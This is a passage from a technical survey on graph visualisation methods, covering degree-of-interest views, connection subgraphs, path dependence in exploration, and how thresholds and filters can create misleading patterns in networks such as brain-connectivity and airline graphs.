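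Three invented cases, with room to show only two, reproduce the effect. Case P is a famous ruling on procedure, one step from the focus, with an importance of 9 and a search match of 0. Case Q is on the right topic but four steps away, with an importance of 2 and a match of 8. Case R is a minor ruling on the topic, one step away, with an importance of 1 and a match of 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out diffusion and doesn't require a connecting path.

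| Weights | P | Q | R | Cases in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 8 | 6 | 5 | P and Q |
| Importance halved | 3.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Q and R |
| Distance doubled | 7 | 2 | 4 | P and R |

Three reasonable settings give all three possible pairs of neighbours. A reader who sees only the first view might conclude that the focus case depends on procedure, while a reader who sees only the second might conclude that it belongs to a line of rulings on the topic.

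In the paper's scenario about the American flag, the analyst raises the weight of the search terms, lowers that of general importance, and starts from a case about an employee who refused to wear a flag on his uniform. The 25 cases in the view include Supreme Court decisions on flag burning, lower-court cases on compulsory salutes, and a group of cases on freedom of expression that don't mention flags. With the original weights, much-cited Supreme Court cases would have been more likely to displace the lower-court ones.

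Later systems have made the score more adjustable. Franke, Beck and Koch (2024), in *Two-point Equidistant Projection and Degree-of-interest Filtering*, let users of a map-based prototype combine distance on the map, distance in the graph, degree, and the area and population of cities, each with its own weight. A city with a high enough score can appear even if it isn't a neighbour of the focus. Their experiment with 72 people compared map projections, so it doesn't show whether people can set such weights well. Abello, Hadlak and colleagues (2013), in *A Modular Degree-of-Interest Specification for the Visual Analysis of Large Dynamic Networks*, extended the score to networks that change over time, and *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2015) describes a score that adapts to what the user has been browsing.

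Jakobsen and Hornbæk (2011), in *Fisheye Interfaces*, object that sliders for the formula hand work back to the user, when the point of a fisheye view was for the program to adapt to the user's focus by itself. The objection seems fair for quick lookups, but it is weaker for an investigation that takes hours, because moving a slider is also an easy way to check whether a case is in the view only because of one choice of weights.

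### Famous cases that crowd out relevant ones

Van Ham and Perer call their evidence anecdotal. Neither is a legal expert, and they recommend long-term field studies with people who are. Their four scenarios show the method working well, but they don't report how many searches went badly. They also concede that the program's choices might seem abstract to users, that looking for a particular citation can be difficult, and that individual edges are still hard to follow in dense clusters.

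Heavily cited procedural cases often appear in the view even when they have little to do with the legal question, and this is the limitation that matters most for readers. Steinman (2006) reports in *The Irrepressible Myth of Celotex* that federal courts had cited Anderson v. Liberty Lobby and Celotex v. Catrett, two 1986 decisions on when a court can decide a case without a trial, more than 70,000 times each. A lawsuit about almost anything may cite them. They are close to many focus nodes and have the highest possible general importance, so the formula favours them twice. Diffusion then passes some of their importance to every case that cites them.

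Van Ham and Perer describe their data as containing every federal case, but the most-cited cases in it have a little over 3,600 citations, so the graph must lack most of the citations that Steinman counted. Someone had therefore already made a selection before the program selected cases by degree of interest, and a user would have had no sign of it.

To reduce the influence of famous cases, van Ham and Perer cap how much citations can add to a case's importance. They judged from the distribution of citations that any above 1,600 add little information, so a case with 3,600 counts the same as one with 1,600. The cap still leaves famous cases far ahead of ordinary rulings. If importance rises in proportion to citations, a case with 3,600 counts eight times as much as one with 200, down from 18 times.

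*GUDIE* (Silva, Aparício and colleagues, 2021) changes the diffusion step instead. It is designed for bank fraud, where a large shop is connected to thousands of customers and analysts often have less than five minutes per case. In van Ham and Perer's formula, a node benefits from its single best neighbour, so a node with thousands of neighbours has thousands of chances to score well. GUDIE can average over the neighbours, making a node's new interest half its old interest plus half the mean of what its neighbours pass on.

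In the earlier example, with every edge at full strength, a has an interest of 2.75 after one round of averaging and d has 1.5, so a still ranks above d and leads to b. But if a had eight more neighbours with no interest of their own, its interest would be only 0.95, which is lower than d's. Under van Ham and Perer's rule, a would get 7.2 in both cases.

Averaging keeps busy nodes from crowding the view, but it can also hide a rare and important connection. In one of Silva and colleagues' test cases, a customer has made a legitimate purchase at a large shop where 10% of transactions are fraudulent. The program leaves out the shop and everything connected through it, including a fraudulent transaction. When the rate is 40%, the program shows the shop but not its other customers. Silva and colleagues regard both results as correct, and for a quick review they probably are. But an investigator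 looking for the one accomplice who used the same shop would want to see the shop and its other customers. The evidence is five small invented examples, and the program gave the intended result in all of them.

### Does general importance help at all?

Jakobsen and Hornbæk question the first term of the formula. They knew of no study that could link better performance to showing generally important items. In their own fisheye view for programmers, people completed tasks about 10% faster on average than with an ordinary editor, though only some kinds of task showed a difference. The most useful lines were those directly related to the code in focus, such as other uses of the same variable. Participants made some use of lines shown for their general importance, such as the headings of nearby methods, but these lines had no clear effect on performance.

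People can also distrust a view when they aren't told why some items are treated as more important. In a study of electronic documents that Jakobsen and Hornbæk describe, the program gave more importance to the first and last paragraphs of each section, which tend to indicate what the section is about. Readers spent less time on the other paragraphs, but they didn't trust the algorithm that had rated those paragraphs less important.

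These findings come from text, where a reader can scroll to whatever the program has hidden, so they may not hold for graphs. The discrimination view included McDonnell Douglas v. Green because of its general importance, and a lawyer would have wanted to see it. The view included the procedural cases for the same reason. A citation count can't be used to separate that case from the procedural ones, and a user who doesn't know the field may not be able to separate them either.

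The first version of Jakobsen and Hornbæk's program had a fixed amount of space for context and shrank or hid the lowest-scoring lines until the rest fitted. The later version includes every line that scores above a threshold and adds a scroll bar, so that a programmer who selects a variable can expect to find all its uses.

Van Ham and Perer's views have a fixed size, which keeps them readable but means that one node can displace another. If y had one more neighbour, with an importance of 20, b would drop out of the three-node view even though b itself had not changed. A node can therefore be absent because others scored higher or because the algorithm filled the view before reaching it.

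## What other ways of growing a view from a query exist, and do they help people?

Van Ham and Perer's method grows a view from a single node, and two users with the same search, focus node and weights get the same view. Other systems start from several nodes, learn from examples that the user marks, or favour neighbours that look unusual. Researchers have compared only a few of these systems with another tool in controlled studies. Those studies measured how well people completed set tasks, not whether they drew false conclusions because parts of the graph were hidden.

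### Connecting chosen nodes

An investigator may already have two names and want to know what connects them. *Fast Discovery of Connection Subgraphs* (Faloutsos, McCurley and Tomkins, 2004) presents a method for finding a small connected subgraph, usually of 20 to 30 nodes, that best captures the relationship. The shortest path is a poor answer because it treats a link through a celebrity like a link through a close friend. Thousands of people have some link to the celebrity, so having that link in common is weak evidence that two people are related.

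Their solution treats the graph as an electrical circuit. Each edge is a resistor, and heavier edges conduct better. The program sets one person at 1 volt and the other at 0, then calculates the current along every edge. That current is proportional to the net number of times a random walker between the two people would cross the edge.

A plain circuit doesn't solve the celebrity problem, since the celebrity's other contacts are dead ends that draw no current. Faloutsos and colleagues therefore make every node leak current by connecting it to the ground with an extra edge, as strong as all its other edges together. A celebrity then leaks heavily, both directly and through its contacts, and a long path loses current at every step. The effect is large even in a small example with three routes between two people, where every ordinary edge has weight 1.

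| Route | Current without leaks | Current with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One mutual friend | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| A chain of two friends | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| A celebrity with 96 other contacts | 0.500 | 0.007 |

The program then builds the view greedily, each time adding the path that delivers the most current per new node.

Faloutsos and colleagues tried this on a graph of 15 million names from the web, with an edge between names that appeared within about ten words of each other. A view of 20 nodes carried 79% to 99% of the current on average, depending on the set of test pairs. These percentages are shares of the current in a smaller graph that a preliminary step had extracted from the full one. When that step kept more of the graph, the share usually fell. For pairs of actors, it fell from 99% to 94%.

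One of their examples connects the mathematician Alan Turing with the actress Sharon Stone. The view contains three intermediaries: Kate Winslet, who starred in a film about the Enigma cipher machine, Gillian Anderson, and the fictional Harry Potter. Faloutsos and colleagues call the Winslet connection fairly strong, but Turing's edges to all three come from only one or two web pages each. Alan Alda, Alan Thicke and Bruce Lee also have direct edges to both Turing and Stone, but the program dropped them because they carried too little current, so a reader of the drawing would not know they existed.

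This method handles exactly two nodes. May, Steiger and colleagues (2012), in *Using Signposts for Navigation in Large Graphs*, extend van Ham and Perer's score to several focus nodes by changing how it measures closeness:

D(x) = ( Σ (1 / (d(x, zᵢ) + 1))^p )^(1/p)

Here d(x, zᵢ) is the number of steps from node x to the focus node zᵢ, the sum runs over all the focus nodes, and the designer chooses p. Suppose two focus nodes are four steps apart. One candidate node is halfway between them, two steps from each. Another is one step from the first focus node and five from the second. With p at 1, both score 0.67. With p at 0.5, the halfway node scores 1.33 and the other 1.24, so the view favours nodes between the two focus nodes. With a very large p, only the nearest focus node counts, so the halfway node scores 0.33 and the other 0.5.

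May and colleagues prefer values below 1. If the neighbourhoods of the focus nodes still don't meet, the program joins them with a short chain of nodes that are already connected in the graph. The chain isn't evidence of a close relationship, because the program would have added one however far apart the focus nodes were.

The program also draws signposts, which are labelled arrows from visible nodes towards hidden regions of the graph. In a graph of diseases and genes, a signpost might be labelled with a category of disease that the user can reach by expanding a particular node. Signposts require data with meaningful labels, which take a great deal of work to write by hand for a large graph.

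### Learning from marked examples

Someone new to a field may not be able to describe what they want, but can often recognise it. *Apolo* (Chau, Kittur and colleagues) lets users put a few papers from a citation graph into groups of their own, such as "collaborative search" and "information visualisation". It then estimates how likely every other paper is to belong to each group, and shows this likelihood by the strength of the paper's colour.

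It does this with belief propagation, in which nodes repeatedly pass their current estimates along the edges. With two groups, a marked example counts as 99% likely to belong to its group, and every other paper starts at 50%. A setting, here 0.58, controls how strongly a paper's group influences its neighbours. If we ignore loops in the graph, a paper linked to one example ends up at 58%, and a paper linked to two examples from the same group at 65%. A paper linked to one example from each group stays at 50%. A paper two steps from a single example reaches only 51%.

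Two people who expand the same paper can get different neighbours if they marked different examples. The program uses only the papers' citations, not their text, so the examples would hardly help it find a highly relevant paper from a community that cites different work.

### Ranking neighbours by surprise

Pienta, Kahng and colleagues, in *FACETS*, develop the adaptive score from *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*. Their program ranks a node's hidden neighbours partly by how unusual their surroundings are. For each candidate, it takes the nodes one step away and looks at how some attribute varies among them, for example critics' ratings in a graph of similar films. It then compares this local distribution P with the distribution G in the whole graph:

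surprise = ½ Σ P(b) log₂(P(b) / Q(b)) + ½ Σ G(b) log₂(G(b) / Q(b))

Each b is a range of values, such as "well reviewed", and Q is the average of P and G. The result, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With several attributes, the program adds up the weighted results.

Suppose half of all films in the graph have good reviews. A film whose neighbours are also evenly split scores 0, and one whose neighbours all have good reviews scores 0.31. But a film with only one neighbour also scores 0.31, whatever that neighbour is like, because a single film can't be evenly split. A film with 1,000 neighbours, 700 of them well reviewed, scores only 0.03, although a split that uneven would almost never arise by chance. The formula ignores the size of the neighbourhood, so obscure nodes can look surprising merely because they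 have few neighbours.

A second score, for interest, favours candidates whose surroundings resemble the nodes the user has already clicked. The program combines this score with the one for surprise. In Pienta and colleagues' example, a user starts from *Miss Congeniality*, and the program suggests the *Big Momma's House* films, which also have undercover plots and were liked more by audiences than by critics. It also suggests *Pretty Woman*, which counts as surprising partly because it has so many links, so this ranking doesn't always lead away from famous nodes.

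The program also draws small charts of the hidden neighbours' attributes beside the graph. The charts don't show individual nodes, but users can tell from them whether the visible neighbours are typical of the rest.

### Networks that change over time

Abello and colleagues designed a score for co-author networks that can help a user find, for example, people whose work has recently changed. The user builds a formula from blocks, each of which gives a value between 0 and 1. One block might use the number of papers an author published this year, another the change since last year, and another the trend over several years. An author who goes from 2 papers to 10 scores high on change, while one who publishes 20 every year scores high on the yearly count. Taking the lower of the two values picks out authors who score high on both, while taking the higher also includes those who score high on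 only one.

Other blocks spread interest to nearby nodes and to earlier or later years. Without this, a node could appear for only one year of an animation.

Abello and colleagues' program merges the dull parts of the network into combined nodes, rather than removing them, until the drawing fits a size the user sets. They applied it to a network of 914,492 nodes spanning 22 years. The user can also point at a node to see which blocks gave it a high value, a feature most systems of this kind lack.

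This flexibility takes skill to use. In *Guidance for Multi-Type Entity Graphs from Text Collections*, Müller, Ballweg and colleagues (2017) judged it too demanding for journalists. Their own program offers four levels of interest for each type of node or link, such as links between people and places.

### Growing a tree

A tree is much easier to read than a tangled graph, so some programs draw one even when the data aren't a tree. *Juniper*, by Nobre, Streit and Lex, lets the user pick a node as the root. It places the root's neighbours on the next level, then their neighbours, and attaches each node only once. It leaves out every edge that would close a loop. Each node gets its own row, which leaves room for a table of its attributes. *TreePlus*, an earlier system by Lee, Parr and colleagues, grows a similar tree from a starting node.

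In the six-island example, a tree with A at the root hides the ferry between B and C. With B at the root, it hides the ferry between A and C, and with any other root, it hides the ferry between A and B. If there were also a ferry between B and D, island D would hang from either B or C in the tree rooted at A, depending on which the program visited first.

Nobre and colleagues show the number of hidden edges in a column next to each node, and draw those edges when the user selects it. They also list each node's degree in the full graph, so the user can tell how much lies outside the view. They point out that this kind of tree works best for questions about the root, since all the root's visible neighbours are attached directly to it.

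### Two users, two pictures

Suppose two people explore the islands with room to show three each, and the program always adds the hidden island with the busiest ferry to one already in view. The person who starts from A sees A, B and C, which all have ferries to one another. The person who starts from F sees D, E and F, where all traffic goes through D. The two views share no islands, and neither includes the ferry between C and D that connects the two groups. The views would match once all six islands were visible, but nobody gets as far as seeing every node in a graph with millions of them.

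What a user ends up seeing can depend on the route taken as well as on the data, which is called path dependence. If every click adds all of a node's neighbours, expanding B and then C gives the same view as expanding C and then B. But order matters when the program discards earlier steps or uses them to choose what to show. In their study, May and colleagues limited the view to the three most recent focus nodes, so a user who visited four nodes in one order would end with a different set from someone who visited them in reverse.

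Müller and colleagues give an example of a program that uses browsing history to choose which nodes to show. Their graph has 1.4 million people, places, organisations and other entities from about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. When a user moves from NATO to ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, most of the nodes in view are new if the program ignores browsing history. If it adds 8% of each node's previous score to its new one, many of the earlier nodes stay. This helps a journalist keep track of the story, but a colleague who reached ISAF from another node could see different connections around it.

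A view can depend too little on its starting point. Müller and colleagues report that in earlier work, scoring nodes as van Ham and Perer do had produced the same subgraph whichever focus node the user picked, so they switched to scoring edges. Users of the node-based version would have agreed with one another, but the view gave them no information about the node they had asked about.

In *Visual Recommendations for Network Navigation* (Crnovrsanin, Liao and colleagues, 2011), a user's view can also depend on which nodes other people selected. The program recommends up to eight nodes at each step, partly by looking for those that past users tended to select along with the current one, a method Amazon used to suggest products. The program gives this method more weight as it collects more history. A node that nobody visited early on may therefore get few recommendations later, and so few visits.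 Crnovrsanin and colleagues acknowledge that the program doesn't tell users why it recommends a node or how much past users influenced the choice.

Views can also disagree because of chance, which can be useful. In *Effectively Visualizing Large Networks Through Sampling*, Rafiei and Curial grow a view by adding a random sample of the edges around it. Users can also keep the visible nodes and replace all the edges between them with a new random sample. If a pattern then disappears, it probably depended heavily on the sample. Programs that always pick the highest-scoring neighbours don't allow this check, because they give the same result every time.

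Instead of choosing a starting node, users of *VIGOR*, by Pienta, Hohman and colleagues, begin with a pattern, such as researchers who have written papers together at two particular conferences. The program finds the matches, merges them into one graph and groups similar ones. The first view then depends on how the user wrote the pattern, but the pattern is visible on the screen.

### What the user studies measured

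Chau and colleagues compared Apolo with Google Scholar. Twelve people unfamiliar with research on user interfaces had to find papers for an update of a survey published in 2000. Each used one tool for 25 minutes and chose up to ten papers on each of two themes. Two experts then judged which papers were relevant, and they mostly agreed.

The Apolo users scored significantly higher. The reported p-value of 0.022 seems to come from a one-tailed test, although the paper describes a two-tailed test, which would give about 0.04. That is still significant, but a study of a dozen people is modest evidence. The Apolo users also started from the survey, in a collection of articles within three citation links of it, while the others had to search all of Google Scholar. This advantage may explain as much of the result as the learning from examples does.

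May and colleagues tested signposts with 13 computing students, who used the program both with and without them. The graph had about 1,500 diseases and genes. Students had to find one node from each of two categories and a path between them, which took five changes of focus. On average they were faster with signposts and changed focus less often, but the paper reports no significance test. The program showed at most three signposts per node, and sometimes none pointed to the region a student needed. The most common problem was that students forgot where they had started and which parts they had already explored. Users who can't remember their route will find it hard to judge how much it affected what they saw.

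For trees, the main evidence is a controlled study of TreePlus. Nobre and colleagues report that TreePlus did better than an ordinary node-and-line drawing on most tasks and that most participants preferred it.

The remaining evidence is weaker. Six journalists at *Der Spiegel* tried Müller and colleagues' program for an hour and liked it, but had no other tool to compare it with. Participants in another study found FACETS easy to learn and exciting to use. Pienta and colleagues, like Perer and Shneiderman, argue that timed tasks would interfere with how people naturally explore. That is a fair objection to measuring speed, but researchers could still ask people afterwards what they believe about the graph.

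Neither Chau and colleagues' Apolo study nor May and colleagues' signpost study directly tested whether the starting node affects what people conclude about the whole graph. In the Apolo study, experts judged the papers that participants chose, so a participant could score well while missing an entire line of research. In the signpost study, students needed to find only one path, so they could succeed even if they thought it was the only one. A more direct test would give two groups different starting nodes in the same graph, let them explore, and ask both the same question about the whole graph, one with a known answer.

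Crnovrsanin and colleagues ran no controlled study, but one of their case studies shows how such a mistake could happen. They explored a made-up record of calls between 400 mobile phones in a criminal organisation. The view showed two groups of phones that called within their own group but never called each other. Pairs of phones from different groups did call the same outsiders. An analyst could easily have concluded that the groups were two separate cells. But when Crnovrsanin and colleagues went back to the call records, they found that one group was active only on days 1 to 7 and the other only on days 8 to 10. The same people had probably changed phones.

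## How can a threshold create patterns that the data do not contain?

The gap between the two groups of phones was in the phone records, and the danger was that an analyst would misread it. A threshold can cause a different kind of error by creating a pattern that the data do not contain. Network scientists have studied this error with random numbers, brain scans and flight records, and it also affects the pruned circuits that researchers extract from language models.

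A threshold keeps or removes each edge, even when the edge's weight is very close to the cutoff. If some nodes have slightly heavier edges than others, they can keep many of their edges while the other nodes lose most of theirs, so a small difference in weight becomes a large difference in degree.

### Hubs made from bell curves

In *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested how much structure a threshold can add to data that have almost none. Their data come from a null model, a deliberately simple random process to compare real data with. Every pair of nodes gets a weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all nodes follow the same rules. An edge connects each pair whose weight reaches the threshold.

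The only structure in the model is that two weights with a node in common have a correlation of ρ, which can be anything from 0 to ½. Weights with no node in common are independent. This is a natural assumption for many kinds of data. If people rate their friendships, for example, a sociable person will tend to have strong ties with everyone, so that person's ratings rise together. We can produce such weights with a simple recipe:

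weight(i, j) = √ρ · (Zᵢ + Zⱼ) + √(1 − 2ρ) · Yᵢⱼ

Zᵢ is a random value for node i, and Yᵢⱼ is random noise for the pair i–j alone. The weights of A–B and A–C are correlated because both include A's value.

The effect of a threshold is easiest to see when ρ is ½, because the noise term vanishes and each weight is about 0.71 times the sum of the two nodes' values. Suppose there are 1,000 nodes and the threshold is 2. A node with a value of 0 keeps edges only to the roughly two nodes with values of at least 2.83. A node with a value of 2 keeps edges to the roughly 200 nodes with values above 0.83. The second node's weights were on average 1.4 higher than the first's before filtering, but it ends up with nearly 90 times as many edges.

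Cantwell and colleagues found the same kind of change with weaker correlations. If we add up the weights at each node before filtering, the totals follow a bell curve. After filtering, the degrees have a heavy tail, meaning that a few hubs have far more edges than the average node. Filtering produces these hubs only when the weights are correlated. The filtered graphs also have short paths between nodes and many times more triangles than a graph of the same density with edges placed at random.

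Researchers often treat hubs, triangles and short paths as signs of a complex system. Cantwell and colleagues conclude that, in a graph made with a simple threshold, these features need not be any more surprising than a bell curve in ordinary data. The model also roughly reproduced the distribution of degrees in three real graphs when they fitted it to school friendships, scientific co-authors and interacting proteins. This doesn't show that the real hubs are artefacts, because the fitting procedure matched the mean and variance of the degrees in advance, and a model can produce the right degrees for the wrong reason.

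The model also fails to produce strong clustering in large graphs. Clustering is the chance that two neighbours of the same node are themselves linked. In the model it falls towards zero as the graph grows, even where the number of triangles per node rises, because the number of pairs of neighbours rises faster. The model doesn't produce communities either, which are groups of nodes with many edges between them and few leading out. Strong clustering or clear communities in a large graph therefore need another explanation.

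### Triangles that correlations force

Many graphs use correlations as edge weights. Two shares may have an edge if their prices move together, and two genes if they tend to be active in the same samples. *Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) calls thresholding probably the most widespread way of making such graphs and says that it "suffers from multiple problems".

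Cantwell and colleagues warn that their model doesn't carry over directly to this case, because correlations limit one another in a way that the model's weights do not. If A has a correlation of 0.8 with B and 0.8 with C, then the correlation between B and C can't be lower than 0.28. The general rule is:

r(B, C) ≥ r(A, B) · r(A, C) − √((1 − r(A, B)²)(1 − r(A, C)²))

With a threshold of 0.25, the edge between B and C is therefore certain to appear, and a reader sees a triangle. B and C may both follow A without interacting with each other. A high threshold would remove this edge, but it would also remove weaker links that are real. So a correlation graph can have many triangles, and quite possibly high clustering, without any three-way interaction in the system it describes.

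### A fixed strength or a fixed share

In brain research, a threshold can create an apparent difference between groups of people. In a common type of study, a scanner records activity across the brain for several minutes while a person rests. Each region is a node, and the weight of the edge between two regions is the correlation between their activity, which neuroscientists call functional connectivity. Nearly every pair of regions has some correlation, so researchers usually filter the graph before measuring it.

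They can keep every edge above a fixed strength, such as 0.3, or keep a fixed share of the edges, such as the strongest 15%. Teaching slides from the Organization for Human Brain Mapping compare the two rules for a patient with schizophrenia and a healthy person (the control):

| Rule | Patient | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength of 0.20 | Keeps 53% of edges | Keeps 75% of edges |
| Fixed share of 20% | Threshold falls at 0.31 | Threshold falls at 0.42 |

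A fixed strength gives the two people different numbers of edges, and most measures of a graph depend on that number. More edges mean shorter paths, for instance, however they are arranged. A fixed share makes the numbers equal, but the program then has to accept weaker correlations from the patient, which are more likely to be noise.

van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017), in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks*, examined what follows from this. Noisy edges fall more or less at random across the brain. Random edges act as shortcuts, which raise a measure called global efficiency (it is high when paths are short), and they seldom complete triangles, which lowers clustering. People with weaker connectivity overall should then appear to have more efficient and less clustered brains.

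Van den Heuvel and colleagues first compared 48 patients with schizophrenia and 44 controls, keeping 15% of the edges. The patients had higher efficiency (p = 0.028) and somewhat lower clustering (p = 0.052), which researchers commonly interpret as a more random organisation of the brain. But the patients' overall connectivity was 4.8% lower. When the researchers removed the four patients with the lowest connectivity and the four controls with the highest, both differences disappeared (p = 0.43 and 0.52). The smaller sample doesn't explain this, since the difference in efficiency remained when they removed the same number of people at random.

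Illness might both weaken connectivity and reorganise the brain, in which case matching the groups would hide a real effect. Van den Heuvel and colleagues therefore studied 466 healthy people. The 100 with the lowest overall connectivity had higher efficiency and lower clustering than the 100 with the highest, so the pattern can arise without illness. The researchers then split each person's scan of about 15 minutes into two halves, and the half with lower connectivity again appeared more efficient. It is unlikely that so many people's brains reorganised in that time, so this is probably the most convincing result in the paper.

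The evidence that noisy edges are the cause is weaker. If they are the cause, the weakest edges kept for people with low connectivity should appear less often in other people's graphs. They did, but the correlation was only 0.16.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues do not argue that the differences reported in brain disorders are false. In their data on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), patients had higher clustering than controls, even after a statistical correction for overall connectivity (p = 0.035). They also point out that such a correction can remove real differences if nearly all the patients have weaker connectivity than the controls.

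Some researchers still believe that keeping a fixed share of edges removes the problem. *Altered functional connectivity of the hippocampus in cortico-subcortical networks*, a study of early psychosis, keeps the same percentage of edges for everyone so that overall connectivity will not introduce differences between patients and controls. The study also keeps the edge weights. In van den Heuvel and colleagues' tests, keeping the weights reduced the effect but didn't always eliminate it.

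Another common precaution is to repeat the analysis with several shares, as *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback Susceptibility* does at 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. This guards against a result that depends on one arbitrary share, but the effect of overall connectivity appeared across almost the whole range from 1% to 35%. Methods that combine results from many thresholds strengthened the effect in the healthy group, because each threshold added an error in the same direction.

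### Which properties survive

Thresholds distort some properties of a graph more than others. Yan, Jeub and colleagues (2018), in *Weight Thresholding on Complex Networks*, gradually removed the lightest edges from four kinds of real graph and measured what changed at each step. The graphs represented the physical wiring between brain regions, flights between airports, trade between countries, and co-authorship between institutions.

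Community detection found much the same groups in the filtered graphs as in the full ones, even after most of the edges had been removed. The division into a dense core and a sparse periphery also survived. The effect on other properties varied from graph to graph. The airline graph soon split into separate pieces, because small airports have only low-weight edges, and its path lengths changed early. The trade graph lost most of its edges with little effect on anything except path lengths and triangles.

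Yan and colleagues attribute the survival of groups to the tendency of heavy edges to connect nodes that have many edges. When they shuffled the weights of the trade graph at random, the groups broke down quickly as edges were removed. Not every graph has this pattern, so a reader should know whether a graph has it before relying on the groups in its filtered version.

The measurements were also somewhat generous. The community algorithm gives slightly different answers each time, and Yan and colleagues reported the best match from many runs. They also left out nodes that had lost all their edges, so a small airport that dropped out of the graph didn't count against the result. Even so, their finding fits well with the null model, in which a threshold created hubs and short paths but no communities. Groups in a filtered graph seem more trustworthy than hubs, path lengths or counts of triangles.

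### A separate test at each node

A single threshold for the whole graph favours nodes with heavy edges. In 2006 the busiest air route in the United States, between Atlanta and Orlando, carried 1,290,488 passengers, while many routes in Alaska carried very few. Any threshold high enough to thin out the routes around Atlanta will delete most routes in Alaska, including some that matter a great deal to the airports there.

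Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, proposed the disparity filter to deal with this. It asks whether an edge carries a surprisingly large share of the total weight at its own node. The comparison is with a node whose weight is divided at random. We can picture the total weight as a stick, broken at k − 1 random points into k pieces, one for each edge. The first piece is longer than a share p of the stick only if every break falls in the remaining part. The chance of that, which is the same for every piece, is the edge's score:

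score = (1 − p)^(k − 1)

A low score means the edge is unusually heavy for that node. The filter keeps an edge if its score at either end is below a chosen level, often 0.05.

One node might have an edge of weight 6 and four edges of weight 1, and another might have ten edges of weight 10. The disparity filter and a global threshold of 8 treat them in opposite ways:

| Edge | Share of the node's weight | Score | Disparity filter at 0.05 | Global threshold of 8 |
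|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 6, beside four of weight 1 | 0.6 | 0.4⁴ = 0.026 | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Weight 1, at the same node | 0.1 | 0.9⁴ = 0.656 | Fails at this end | Removes it |
| Weight 10, one of ten equal edges | 0.1 | 0.9⁹ = 0.387 | Fails at this end | Keeps it |

An edge that fails at one end may still pass at the other. For example, one of the ten equal edges could be by far the heaviest connection of the small node it leads to.

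Serrano and colleagues applied the disparity filter to 1,078 US airports and 11,890 routes. At a level of 0.05 it kept 17% of the routes, which carried 83% of the passengers and served 66% of the airports. A global threshold that kept a similar number of routes lost most of the airports. At a stricter level, the filtered drawing showed regional hubs in Alaska and the Midwest surrounded by the small airports they serve. *backbone* (2022), which describes software for these filters, shows the same effect in a toy hub-and-spoke graph. The disparity filter preserves the graph's shape, which a threshold set at the average weight preserves poorly.

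The filter has its own bias, against nodes with few edges. A third of the airports disappeared even at 0.05. An airport with a single route has to send all its traffic along it, so that share is not evidence that the route matters, and the filter keeps the route only if it is unusually heavy for the airport at the other end. Nodes with two or three edges are also hard to keep. With two edges, one of them must carry more than 95% of the node's weight. In the island example, the lowest score is 0.14, for the ferry between D and E, so at 0.05 the filter would remove every ferry.

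A low score doesn't prove that an edge is important. Each edge has two chances to pass at the 5% threshold, so if passengers at every airport divided at random among its routes, up to 10% of the routes could be expected to pass. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that the method is useful only where weights vary widely, both across the graph and among the edges of single nodes. Elsewhere it may do no better than a global threshold.

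The disparity filter can probably create patterns too. The degrees in the full airport graph don't follow a pure power law, a heavy-tailed curve much discussed in network science, but after filtering they do. Serrano and colleagues say the filter "reveals" the law. But when Cantwell and colleagues ran the disparity filter on their own random data, the spread of degrees grew with the correlation between weights, much as it had with an ordinary threshold. A power law that appears only after filtering might therefore be a fact about air travel or a product of the filter, and we can't tell which from the filtered graph alone.

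### What people see in a reduced drawing

All these results concern numbers calculated from the graph, but a reader looks at a drawing, and two graphs with similar numbers can look very different. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Graph Sampling*, tested what people perceive after a program has removed 80% of the nodes. They compared five methods of random sampling rather than using a threshold. One method picks nodes at random, while another takes a random walk along the edges and keeps the nodes it visits.

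In the first experiment, 20 people looked at reduced graphs in which the original hubs were highlighted, and clicked on those that still looked like hubs. They picked 4.3 on average in graphs reduced by random walk, but only 0.3 in graphs reduced by random node sampling. The random walk kept fewer of the original hubs than some other methods, but it kept more of the edges around them, and people recognise a hub by its edges. Ranking the methods by the number of surviving hubs would therefore have put them in the wrong order for a human reader.

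The same people then rated how well each method preserved clusters, with the full graph beside the samples. The random walk did well on some calculated measures, such as average cluster size. But participants preferred two methods that took nodes from all over the graph, because they mostly judged by the number of clusters they could see, and the random walk sometimes missed whole clusters. In a third experiment, participants thought random nodes covered more of the original drawing than the random walk did, even for graphs where the two covered a similar area of the screen.

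Wu and colleagues kept the remaining nodes in their positions from the full drawing, and some participants used these positions to guess where the clusters had been. This helped participants in the study, but it could also lead a reader to see a group that the visible edges don't support.

The experiments measured how much real structure people still recognised. People can also make the opposite error and see a hub or cluster that the full graph doesn't contain, which Wu and colleagues left for future work. Their design would have made such errors hard to detect because participants, unlike someone who sees only a filtered drawing, had the original hubs marked for them or the full graph in view.

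### Filters that change more than the user asked

A filter on one attribute can also change the mix of others. *Adaptive Contextualization* (Gotz, Sun and Cao, 2016) gives examples from medical records. A researcher who keeps only patients with emergency admissions also gets a larger share of people with sudden illnesses. Keeping only patients who take a certain drug may make the group much older. The researcher may not notice these changes, because a screen can usually show fewer than 20 attributes at once and the cancer database in the paper's example has more than 100,000. One study used 12 filter conditions to reduce its six million patients to 2,640.

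Their program compares each attribute before and after filtering with a measure called the Hellinger distance:

H = √( ½ Σ (√a − √b)² )

Here a and b are the shares of patients with a given value before and after filtering, and the sum runs over all values. The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two groups have no values in common. If half the patients were over 65 before filtering and 80% afterwards, the distance is 0.23. The program averages the distances over all attributes except the ones the user filtered on, since those are supposed to change, and warns the user with a colour when the average is high.

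An average over 3,000 attributes can hide a serious shift in one of them, because a complete change in a single attribute adds only 0.0003 to the average. The program therefore also lists the attributes that have changed most, and this list is probably more useful than the average.

Gotz and colleagues tested the program on 18 people, half of whom used a version without the warnings. Those with the full version were significantly faster at finding what a filter had changed and at judging which of two earlier datasets was closer to the current one. Both groups nearly always got the right answer. People without the warnings rated their confidence in their judgement about bias in the final dataset at 3.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for people with them.

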